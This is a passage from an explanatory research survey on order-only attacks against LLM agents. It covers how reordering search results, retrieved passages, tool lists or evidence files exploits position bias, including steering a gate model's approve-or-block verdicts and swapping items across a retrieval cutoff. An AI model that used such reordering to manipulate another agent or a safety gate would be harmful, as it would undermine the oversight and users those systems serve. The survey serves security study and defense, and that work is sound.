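# Steering AI agents by changing the order of what they read

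## What does an adversary who controls only the order control?

An LLM agent is a language model that calls tools, reads what they return, and then acts or makes a choice. People use agents to look up rules, compare products or run tasks on a computer. Much of what an agent reads comes as a list, such as search results, passages from a company's files, items for sale or tools it could call next, and usually another party has ordered that list. Language models tend to weight an item partly by its position. Researchers call this position bias, or primacy bias when it favors the first item. The order can therefore affect the agent's choice even if every word in the list is true, so security researchers study ordering as a possible means of attack, alongside the better-known attacks that plant false or malicious text.

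### From a query to a decision

OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for developers who want a model to answer from their own files, gives the example of an employee who asks a company assistant how tall the main office building is. The software can first rewrite the question as a short query, "primary office building height". It then passes the query to a retriever, the component that searches a large collection and returns candidates. By then the system has split every file into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with neighboring chunks overlapping by 400, and converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. The retriever looks for chunks whose embeddings are close to the query's, so a question about when people went to the moon can retrieve a sentence about the first lunar landing even though they share almost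 no words.

A reranker then reorders the candidates, typically using a slower and more careful estimate of relevance. The software keeps the top k items, where the developer or the provider sets k, and drops the rest. OpenAI's guide gives a default of 10 and a maximum of 50. OpenAI's *File Search* describes an older interface that puts at most 20 chunks into the model's input by default. Finally, the model reads one long text containing the question and the k items, one after another, and writes its answer. Engineers call the whole method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

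An agent may go around this loop several times. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) archived every step of an agent built on GPT-5.4 as it answered 129 everyday questions from the web. The agent could make up to 15 search calls before it had to answer, and each call returned five pages with up to 10,000 characters of text per page. For the median question, it saw 12 different documents and cited six. Other agents read in two stages. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), a search returns only short snippets and the agent picks which documents to open, so the order of results can influence both what it reads and what it concludes.

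When there are too many tools to show at once, they reach the model in much the same way. Anthropic's *Tool search* allows a catalog of up to 10,000 tools, and each search returns at most five by default. The model chooses among the tools it can see, so it can't choose the tool ranked sixth unless a later search returns it.

### Ordering, selecting and writing

An order-only adversary can rearrange the items an agent reads but cannot add, remove or reword any of them. Bounite and Iklassov (2026) define such an adversary in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*. They consider a gate, a model that reads a proposed action together with the policy and the conversation, then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Whoever wants the action approved also assembles the request. In their threat model, this requester can choose the order of the evidence but cannot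 change its wording, the policy or the gate's model.

An adversary who controls only the order is weak by the standards of the field. One who selects the items decides which of them enter the list at all, and can build a one-sided file out of honest documents. One who writes an item can put anything into it, including an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that an agent reads and meant to redirect it. But *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that a retriever passes on only its top results, which rarely include a malicious text that nobody has tuned for the search. *ObliInjection* (2025) studies nearly the reverse of the order-only case, in which an attacker writes one item but does not know where in the input it will land.

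Experiments can easily confuse the effect of ordering items with the effect of selecting them, and the two can differ greatly in size. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, read 50 posts about remote work and then choose a company policy on a three-step scale from office-first to remote-first. With 40 office-leaning posts and 10 neutral ones, 34 of 50 runs ended one step closer to office-first than they did with 40 remote-leaning posts, an average shift of 0.68 steps. When Usman kept a balanced set of 50 posts fixed and changed only whether the office-leaning or remote-leaning ones came last, the average shift was 0.06 steps, too small to distinguish from zero. A second model, Gemma 4-e4b, gave the same middle answer in all 300 runs, whatever it read. Results from two small models and one synthetic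 question cannot show that order is harmless in general, but they illustrate why an experimenter has to rule out a composition effect, a change in the decision caused by which items the agent sees, before attributing the change to order.

### What a cutoff adds

An adversary who can only reorder search results can still keep a document out of the model's input. Suppose a search returns ten documents and the agent reads the top five. Swapping the documents at ranks 5 and 6 removes one from the model's input and adds the other. All ten remain unchanged in the search log, and anyone who checks the collection for tampering will find nothing wrong.

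How much an adversary gains by controlling the order depends on where in the pipeline it acts. If it can reorder only the five items that made the cutoff, it can produce 5! = 120 different inputs, all with the same content. If it can order the ten candidates before the cutoff, it also determines which five get through, and can produce 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 inputs from 252 different sets of five. A later reranker may undo the adversary's ordering, but it can't restore candidates that an earlier cut removed.

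Cutoffs used in practice exclude much of the evidence a retriever finds. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, compared several retrievers on questions with known evidence documents. The best retriever had 14.5% of those documents in its top five results and 47.7% in its top hundred, so about 70% of the evidence in the top hundred ranked below fifth. An adversary who controls the order of those hundred results can move a lot of useful evidence above or below the cutoff. The agent has some protection because a later search can return a document that an earlier one left out, and an agent with 15 search calls has more chances to recover it than a system that searches once.

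A party that arranges a list before the cutoff also has some control over which items the agent reads, so strictly speaking it controls more than order. An experiment on order alone has to hold the k items fixed and rearrange them only within the model's input.

### Who arranges the list

Search engines rank pages and marketplaces rank products, while an advertiser who buys placement controls only one slot. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a server sends a list of the tools it offers. The specification recommends that the server keep the same order from one request to the next, because a stable list takes less work to process, but the server's operator chooses that order. The agent's own software may sort the list again. In a gate like the one Bounite and Iklassov describe, the person who assembles the file of evidence controls its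 order and also has the most to gain.

Sometimes the order is set by accident. Bounite and Iklassov ran Agent Security Bench, a test that offers an agent a malicious tool among harmless ones and records whether the attack succeeds. The benchmark's code stores the tool names in a Python set, and the order in which Python lists them depends on the hash seed, a random number it draws each time the program starts. Whether the agent saw the malicious tool first or last therefore depended on that seed.

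The best-documented case of deliberate placement involves people rather than agents. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own price-comparison service, Google Shopping, in its search results. The Commission's announcement, *Antitrust* (2017), reports that Google displayed its own service at or near the top, while rival services were subject to the ordinary ranking algorithms, which demoted them. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four on average. In the Commission's click data for desktop computers, the ten results on page one together received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top result alone received about 35%. The first result on page two received about 1%.

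Those figures do not separate position from quality, because a good search engine puts better pages first. Better evidence comes from the Commission's finding that moving the first result down to third place cut its clicks by about half, with the page unchanged. This is close to an order-only experiment on human readers. The effects on traffic were much larger (a 45-fold rise for Google's service in the United Kingdom since the practice began, sudden falls of up to 92% for certain rivals in Germany), but they reflect the whole practice. For most users, a service on page four has dropped out of the list, so the case mixes ordering with selection, as a cutoff does. The Commission ordered Google to apply the same methods of positioning and display to rivals as to itself. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024 (Gupta, *Google fined €2.42B for favouring its own shopping service*,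 2017, since updated).

### When rank is information

According to its fact sheet on the decision, which EUbusiness reprinted, the Commission did not object to Google's generic search algorithms or to demotions as such. People use a search engine because it puts the more relevant pages first, so an agent that gives the top result extra weight may be using good information.

In Selvam and Ghosh's data, the agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at rank 1 and 42.8% of those at rank 5, a gap of 42.3 points. To see how much position alone contributed, they took 113 pairs of documents, each pair from the same search, that appeared to support the same fact. They swapped the two documents, left the rest of the record unchanged and had the model write the answer again. A document's chance of being cited was 7.9 points higher in the better position, but in a second test on held-out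 data the difference was 0.0. Subtracting 7.9 from 42.3 does not give the effect of relevance, because the pairs are a different population from the full set of results. Still, treating the whole gap as position bias would probably overestimate that bias several times over.

Their pairs are close to being exchangeable. Items are exchangeable when their order should carry no information for the task. This is true of the options in a multiple-choice question and usually of documents in an evidence file or tools in a catalog, but not of conversation turns or recipe steps. Whether search results are exchangeable depends on what the ranking means and whether the agent has been told. Bounite and Iklassov ask evaluators to declare in advance which collections count as unordered, so that no one can decide this after seeing the evaluation results.

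When items are exchangeable, an agent whose decision changes with their order is making an error. Ranked results are harder to judge, because an agent that follows a forged ranking may be reasoning well from a false signal. Training the agent to ignore rank would also remove the benefit of honest rankings. An adversary who controls the order can exploit either the error or the agent's trust in rankings.

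### Counting flips

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision differs between two orders of the same items. For N cases and two orders π and π′,

$$F(\pi,\pi') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[d_i(\pi)\neq d_i(\pi')\right]$$

where d<sub>i</sub>(π) is the agent's decision in case i when it reads the items in order π, and the bracket counts 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. Bounite and Iklassov use the same formula under the name "influence".

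Models also change some answers between two identical runs, with the same items in the same order. The rate at which they do so is the rerun floor, and a flip rate is evidence of an order effect only to the extent that it exceeds this floor. Suppose an agent picks one of five hotels in each of 100 cases. Reversing every list changes 12 choices, and running the original lists a second time changes 3. The flip rate is 12%, the floor is 3%, and order might explain the excess of 9 points. With only 100 cases, this estimate is imprecise. If the two counts are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 2 to 16 points. With 1,000 cases and the same percentages, it would run from about 7 to 11.

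Noise floors vary a lot between systems. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured them for tool calls in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, and two of the studies above measured them for other decisions.

| Study | What they repeated | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tool calls by three models, 150 cases, ten runs each | 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% (at least once in ten runs) |
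| Bounite and Iklassov | Attack outcomes for seven open-weight agents, on a server set up to be deterministic | 0% |
| Bounite and Iklassov | Attack outcomes for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, through Google's public service | 13.8% and 8.1% |
| Selvam and Ghosh | Whether GPT-5.4 cites a given source | 15% |

Chen and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to zero. That should make the model deterministic, but Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lists several reasons why it may not, including rounding in the arithmetic and the way a provider batches requests from different users. Yagubyan's own "flip rate" is a different quantity, the share of repeated trials that disagree with the majority answer. If 14% of trials go against the majority in a two-way choice, two random trials will disagree about 24% of the time, so the two measures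 aren't directly comparable.

An excess of zero doesn't prove that order has no effect. Bounite and Iklassov describe an attack that succeeds 50% of the time under one order and 60% under another. Two runs under different orders will disagree 50% of the time, as will two runs under the first order. Only measuring the success rate for each order over repeated runs would detect the difference.

The flip rate also doesn't measure whether a change in order helps or hurts the adversary. When Bounite and Iklassov changed the hash seed, and with it the tool order, for an agent built on Gemma-3-27B, 7.0% of the verdicts changed. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack reached its goal, was 8.2% both times, because as many attacks began to fail as began to succeed. An adversary who had to use the same order for every case would have gained nothing by choosing between those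 two, but one who could choose separately for each case would have succeeded wherever either order worked.

The number of orders an experimenter tries matters for the same reason. Bounite and Iklassov showed 98 proposed actions to six models acting as gates, and varied the order of the evidence for each action while keeping its content the same. Depending on the model, the decision differed in 7% to 47% of comparisons between two random orders, against at most 2.8% between identical presentations. Across the nine or eleven orders they tried per action, 17% to 91% of the actions received at least two different decisions.

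## Why does a language model's answer depend on the order of its input?

Reshuffling the evidence in Bounite and Iklassov's tests left every word the same, so when the gates changed a verdict, the difference arose inside the model. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. Order affects a transformer through a rule about which words can draw on which others and through a code for each word's position.

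### How a transformer reads a list

The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each vector with information from other tokens. The layer first computes three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The product of token i's query and token j's key gives a score, roughly how relevant j is to i. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and token i receives a mixture of values in those proportions:

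$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{update}_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key vector.

The condition j ≤ i, called the causal mask, lets a token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy that token instead of predicting it.

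The second reason is position encoding. An absolute encoding adds a code for each token's position to that token's vector. A relative encoding changes the attention score between two tokens according to the distance between them. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. The more common RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so that their dot product depends on how far apart they are.

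Attention depends on the order of its input only because of the causal mask and the position encoding. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) point out in *Set-LLM* that a model with neither would treat its input as a bag of words and could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Kazemnejad and colleagues had already proved that a network can reconstruct the order of its input from the causal mask, so removing the position encoding alone would not make a model insensitive to order.

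### What a swap changes

Suppose the input is passage A, then passage B, then a question. The model computes the vectors for A without any information from B, but the vectors for B contain information from A. If each passage gives the price of a hotel, the vectors for B's price can encode which hotel is cheaper, while those for A's price can't. Swapping the passages reverses this. The model can use both passages when it processes the question in either order, but the swap changes the passages' vectors and their distances from the question.

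A model can also stop choosing an item when only the other items move. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that handles images and text, which cartoon character was on a clock. The model chose the right answer, Mickey Mouse, when it was the second of four options. When they reordered the three wrong options but left Mickey Mouse second, the model switched to Bugs Bunny.

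To find where such differences begin, they ran all 24 orders of the options for 75 four-option questions and measured which option the model leaned toward at 225 points inside the network. The measurements first differed between orders at the output of the first attention step. Next, the researchers tied each option's position code, its place in the mask, or both to the option's content instead of its place in the list.

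| Tied to content | Questions with the same answer in all 24 orders |
|---|---|
| Neither | 49% |
| Position code only | 20% |
| Mask only | 27% |
| Both | 96% |

Correcting only one of the mask and the position code made the model less consistent, presumably because the two then implied conflicting orders. With both corrected, two other small models reached 95% consistency. The remaining inconsistency appears to come from rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a related design that also kept the options from drawing on one another, Cheng and colleagues raised consistency from 93% to 100% just by using more precise arithmetic.

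### The U-shaped curve

None of this explains why some positions affect the answer more than others. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu, Lin and colleagues, made that question prominent. They gave each model 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were those that a retriever ranked as most relevant among the passages without it. Only the position of the passage with the answer varied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, by the position of that passage, and with no passages.

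| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when the passage containing the answer came tenth than when it was given no passages at all. Its U-shaped accuracy curve, highest when the answer was near the start or end of the input, became the standard picture of position bias, but not every model tested showed the same pattern. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points across positions, and LongChat mostly did better when the answer was near the front.

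Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested several explanations. A model might have learned that search results come best first, so they shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random, but the U-shaped curve remained. MPT-30B showed the curve even before instruction tuning, the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, so that stage can't be the only cause. They then tried repeating the question before the passages, so that the model could process each passage after reading the question. This nearly solved a simpler task, looking up a code in a long list, but hardly changed the curve for real questions.

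The paper's most suggestive comparison involved Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask, so it can process each passage in light of all the others. Within the input length it was trained on, its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points depending on where the relevant passage appeared. On longer inputs, its accuracy also dropped when that passage was in the middle, as it did for other models.

### Why the ends gain weight

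The mask can favor early tokens even when attention is spread evenly. Suppose there are four tokens, and each attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the last token is an equal blend of all four. The second layer averages the four vectors again, but by then the second vector is already half token 1, the third is one-third token 1, and the fourth is one-quarter token 1. Early tokens therefore influence the last one both directly and through the tokens in between.

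| Share of the last token's final vector from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version of the first three rows. In a network made only of causal attention, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of the text. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this but doesn't stop it.

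Real models, even deep ones, don't behave like this. Wu and colleagues left the difference unexplained, but two papers from 2026 attribute it to residual connections, which add each layer's update to the old vector instead of replacing it. The table's last row includes a simple version of these connections, and a U shape appears with just two layers. The final token keeps much of its own content, the first gains from the mask, and the tokens in between have neither advantage.

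Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that the causal mask shifts influence toward the start of the input, while stronger residual connections shift it toward the end. Their proof assumes a regularity condition that holds almost exactly in the models they checked. Position encodings that favor nearby tokens also shift influence toward the end. They then predicted how much each position should influence the next word and compared these predictions with measurements on trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average error across 30 combinations of model and text collection was 0.09, against 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

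The U shape may exist even before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derived an exact formula for it in a simplified network with random weights, and found the same shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, with or without RoPE. The trained version still had the overall U, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

Distance decay is the oldest explanation for why models favor the end of their input. A position encoding can favor nearby tokens within each layer, but the causal mask counteracts this preference across layers. Wu and colleagues show that with an ALiBi-style penalty of m per token, influence after t layers peaks about t/(e<sup>m</sup> − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 300 tokens for 32 layers and 600 for 64. RoPE's decay is much more gradual, at least in the simplified case they analyze.

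In a related phenomenon called attention sinks, the first few tokens receive disproportionately high attention weights (*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, 2026). One common explanation is that softmax can't give any token a weight of exactly zero, so models learn to put surplus attention on the first token. Wu and colleagues argue instead that sinks result from the mask. Their theory correctly predicts that sinks form on the very first token of the input even when each token can attend only to a short window. In an agent's input, though, that token usually belongs to the instructions, so a sink there would not by itself favor the first passage.

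The theorems are about influence, or how strongly a token affects the model's internal state or its next word. They don't show that the model will answer worse when the evidence is in the middle. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that connection to future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that influence measures retrieval accuracy.

### Habits from training

Training can strengthen or offset the initial position bias. Wu and colleagues trained tiny networks to find which of eight items matched a query and return its label. When the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks favored items near the front, and networks with more layers did so more strongly. None showed a U-shaped bias, which favors both the beginning and the end. That bias appeared when the match was either first or last in every training example and the network had a position encoding.

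*Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports similar results with memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Models trained to recall a whole list favored its beginning, those trained to recall recent items favored its end, and those trained on both tasks showed the U-shaped pattern. Predicting ordinary text may require similar recall, since a writer often states the subject at the start and the next word depends heavily on the last few. But nobody has shown how much of the bias in a commercial model comes from its training text.

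Differences within one model family also suggest that the basic architecture is not the only cause. In tests by Liu, Lin and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 favored only the end of its input, while the 13- and 70-billion versions favored both the beginning and the end. Further training of the 13-billion version reduced the accuracy gap between its best and worst positions from 20 points to 10.

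### What newer models show

Later studies found that position affects accuracy in several different patterns. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with evidence near the end of the input, and on long inputs often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that the U-shaped pattern was clearest when the input filled no more than half of the context window, the longest input a model accepts. Beyond that point, the advantage of being near the start faded, and accuracy depended mainly on how close the evidence was to the end. The same passages in the same order could therefore produce a different bias in a model with a larger window.

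The evidence is mixed on whether newer models still have this problem. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026), which tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok-4 and GPT-4, concluded that newer generations had largely overcome their weakness with information in the middle of the input, although accuracy on one task fell to little more than 50% beyond about 70,000 tokens. But *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) still found lower accuracy for middle passages in three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family. Steering the models' attention toward those passages raised accuracy there above accuracy at the beginning and end. This suggests that the models had the information but gave it too little weight.

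Finding a fact is also an easier test than choosing between comparable items. A model that can find one relevant sentence anywhere in a long file may still favor whichever of two comparable hotels it reads about first.

### Primacy instead of a U

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, studied models that answer questions about a picture with the help of retrieved Wikipedia passages. For each question, they built three inputs from the same ten passages, placing the one with the answer first, fifth or last and keeping the other nine in the same order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of questions correctly when that passage came first, 32.3% when it came fifth and 28.6% when it came last. In all six combinations of three models and two question sets, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the passage first than with it last, and only one combination showed any recovery in accuracy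 at the end. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL had a smaller gap of 10.5 points, mainly because it made better use of the later passages.

To find the cause, they first removed the picture. This widened the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 16.5 to 22.6 points on the first question set and did not shrink it in the two other combinations they tried, so the bias comes from how the models read text. The model might also have favored the passage most similar to the question, which a retriever puts first. To separate similarity from position, they put the correct passage last and reversed the order of the other nine. The model followed position. Among the errors copied from a wrong passage, 73 now came from the least similar passage, in first place, and 7 from the most similar, in ninth.

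In another test, on 240 questions with at least two answer-bearing passages, they varied how many of these the model saw and where.

| Places of the answer-bearing passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50.8% |
| 1st and 10th | 53.8% |
| 5th and 10th | 41.7% |
| 10th | 34.6% |

One good passage in first place mattered more than two further down. Liu, Gu and colleagues say the mechanism is still unknown. They consider habits from instruction tuning a possible cause but did not test this.

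*Who is in the Spotlight* (Yao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of similar systems, reported a U-shaped pattern, with accuracy lower when the answer was in the middle than at either end. However, the differences between positions were smaller, and the shape depended on the material. With three text passages, GPT-4o scored 50.8% when the answer came first, 45.1% in the middle and 46.8% at the end, which is closer to an advantage for the first position than to a symmetrical U. With three charts, it did best when the right one came last.

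All three models in *Lost at the End* also favored the first passage on the text-only questions from the 2023 study, by 5 to 7 points, while Llama-2-7B had favored the end on that task. These models are similar in size, and all have causal masks and residual connections, so those shared parts can't determine whether a model favors the start or the end. An adversary would have to measure the bias of the model it wants to influence.

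### Why a small bias flips only close calls

How often a bias changes a decision depends on how far apart the options already are. Suppose an agent gives options A and B the scores s<sub>A</sub> and s<sub>B</sub>, and whichever comes first gets a fixed bonus of 0.5. In a logistic choice, which is softmax applied to two options, the probability of choosing A when it comes first is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+0.5)}}$$

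and when A comes second the bonus is subtracted instead.

| A's lead before the bonus | A listed first | A listed second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points |
| 3 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 4.7 points |

The contrast is sharper for an agent that always takes the higher score. Swapping the order reverses its choice exactly when the lead is between −0.5 and 0.5. If leads are spread evenly between −3 and 3 across cases, the flip rate is 17%. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is 50%, with the same bias. The flip rate therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the model, and a benchmark full of easy choices can make a biased model look safe.

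An adversary therefore benefits most from controlling order when the agent is choosing among options of similar quality, such as similar products. A bonus from position that is too small to make the agent pick a bad option could still change many of these choices.

The fixed bonus is a simplification. In the Mickey Mouse example, the right answer stayed in the same position, so reordering its neighbors must have changed the scores themselves. How close the scores are also depends on the model. A person would easily tell a passage that answers the question from one about a different city, but the models in *Lost at the End* answered only 50% to 72% of questions correctly even when given only the right passage. Models that make this many mistakes may score right and wrong passages almost equally, in which case position could easily determine the answer.

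## Does the order of retrieved passages change answers?

In *Lost at the End*, the models' accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points when the only passage with the answer was moved from first place to last. An ordinary search may return three passages with the answer or none, mixed with others that look right but aren't. Reordering results like these changes average accuracy much less. That is reassuring for a developer who wants more correct answers, but an adversary may need to change only one answer, and that change might not show up in the average.

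### Passages that look right

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, call a passage distracting if it is related to the question but doesn't contain the answer. To measure how distracting a passage is, they show a model the question and that passage alone, and tell it to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

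$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{model declines}\mid q,p)$$

They call an irrelevant passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2.

Their questions came from three benchmarks: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. For each question, they searched 27 million short Wikipedia passages by matching keywords or comparing embeddings, with or without a reranker. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one hard distractor in the top ten, as scored with Qwen 2.5 7B.

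| Search method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 55.4 | 36.6 | 59.6 | 50.5 |
| Keywords and reranker | 68.6 | 42.2 | 68.0 | 59.6 |
| Embeddings | 73.2 | 42.6 | 72.6 | 62.8 |
| Embeddings and reranker | 76.0 | 44.6 | 76.0 | 65.5 |

The paper's headline figure, over 60% of questions, is an average for the embedding searches, and the figure for TriviaQA is well below it. The methods that found more relevant passages also found more hard distractors, presumably because a passage about the right person or event looks relevant whether or not it contains the answer. In their conclusion, Cuconasu and colleagues write that retrieved passages lowered accuracy in more than 60% of the test questions. Their count doesn't support that claim, because it includes every question where a hard distractor was present, whether or not it changed the answer.

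### Position helps wrong passages too

Next they gave Qwen 2.5 7B five passages followed by a question, and moved the one relevant passage through all five positions. The other four passages were either all weak distractors or three weak distractors and a hard one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
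|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| 3rd | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| 5th | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Even in this controlled test, the position of the relevant passage made a difference of less than 4 points without a hard distractor. Qwen was also the most sensitive to position of the four models tested. The other three were Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Comparing controlled tests with real retrieval therefore partly means comparing different study setups, since *Lost at the End* used other models, harder questions and twice as many passages.

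The positions that help the model use a relevant passage also make a hard distractor more harmful. When the researchers moved one hard distractor among four weak ones, with no relevant passage present, the set's distracting effect was 36% to 44% with the hard distractor at either end and 28% to 34% with it in between.

### Reordering real search results

If a developer knows which positions a model favors, an obvious plan is to put the highest-ranked passages there. Cuconasu and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 1,500 questions, using whatever the search returned. They compared five arrangements of the top five passages:

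- in rank order;
- in reverse, so that the top-ranked passage came right before the question;
- at random;
- with the highest-ranked passages in the positions where the model had made the best use of a relevant one (for Qwen, the fifth, then the first);
- with the highest-ranked passages in the positions where a hard distractor had done the least harm (for Qwen, the third, then the second).

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they used embeddings and a reranker.

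| Model | Rank order | Reversed | Random | Best for relevant passages | Least harm from distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

The researchers found no significant difference between random order and any other arrangement, with one exception when there were ten passages. When Qwen used the embedding search without a reranker, the arrangement designed for relevant passages scored 71.0%, against 68.9% for random order. One such result among many comparisons could easily be due to chance.

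### Why the effect shrinks

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the small differences to the mix of relevant passages and hard distractors at the top of the ranking. Moving the top-ranked passage into a favored position helps if the passage is relevant and hurts if it is a hard distractor.

In their controlled tests, Qwen answered 76.7% of questions correctly when the relevant passage was fifth and the hard distractor was third, but 71.6% when the two were swapped. If the top-ranked passage is relevant for half the questions and a hard distractor for the other half, moving it from third to fifth gains about 5 points on the first half and loses about 5 on the second, so these opposing effects cancel out on average.

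The effects cancel because the rule uses only the passage's rank. An adversary who can read the passages knows which one is misleading and can choose the worse order every time. The result for real retrieval therefore shows only that these simple rules don't help much. Order may still have a large effect on individual questions.

Other factors also reduce the average effect. A search may return no relevant passage, and then reordering can't supply the missing fact. It may also return several relevant passages, so moving one matters less. A model may also be able to answer without the passages. Without any, Llama 3.3 70B answered 92.2% of the TriviaQA questions and 49.6% of the PopQA questions. The three smaller models had far less knowledge of PopQA's subjects, and moving the relevant passage affected them more there than on the other benchmarks.

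### Pushing a good passage down

A search engine usually puts good passages near the top already, so reordering can hurt more than it can help. In *Lost at the End*, Liu and colleagues tested this on the 254 of 496 questions for which a real search had placed a correct passage in the top ten, changing only that passage's position.

| Position of the right passage | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Where the search had put it | 47.6% |
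| Moved to first | 50.8% |
| Moved to last | 42.1% |

Moving it to first produced a gain of 3.1 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions. The 5.5-point loss from moving it to last was large enough to distinguish from chance. If reordering made no difference to the other 242 questions, the overall loss would be about 3 points, well below the 16.5-point gap between first and last place for the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in the controlled test.

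Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. When Liu and colleagues reversed the nine wrong passages, accuracy rose by 2.4 points, again too little to distinguish from chance. But the number of wrong answers copied from the most similar passage fell from 111 to 7. These counts are approximate because they rely on matching the answer's words to the passages, but that can't explain such a large drop.

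In one of their examples, the question was who operates Dresden's main railway station. When the right passage came last, the model copied its answer from the top-ranked wrong passage and named a company that runs the Munich underground. An adversary who wants the agent to name a particular company would care which wrong answer it gave, but a benchmark counts all wrong answers equally.

Two orders can have the same accuracy and still lead to different answers on most questions. If each order produces correct answers to 71% of questions and their errors never overlap, the answers differ on 58% of questions. Neither research team reported how often reordering changed the whole answer, so the rate for real search results is unknown.

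### Evidence that models follow content

Measuring how much each passage contributes to an answer gives a more direct view of position bias. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, each reading ten documents. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among contributors. A document's value is estimated by running the model with many subsets of the documents and averaging how much adding that document changes the probability of the words in the answer.

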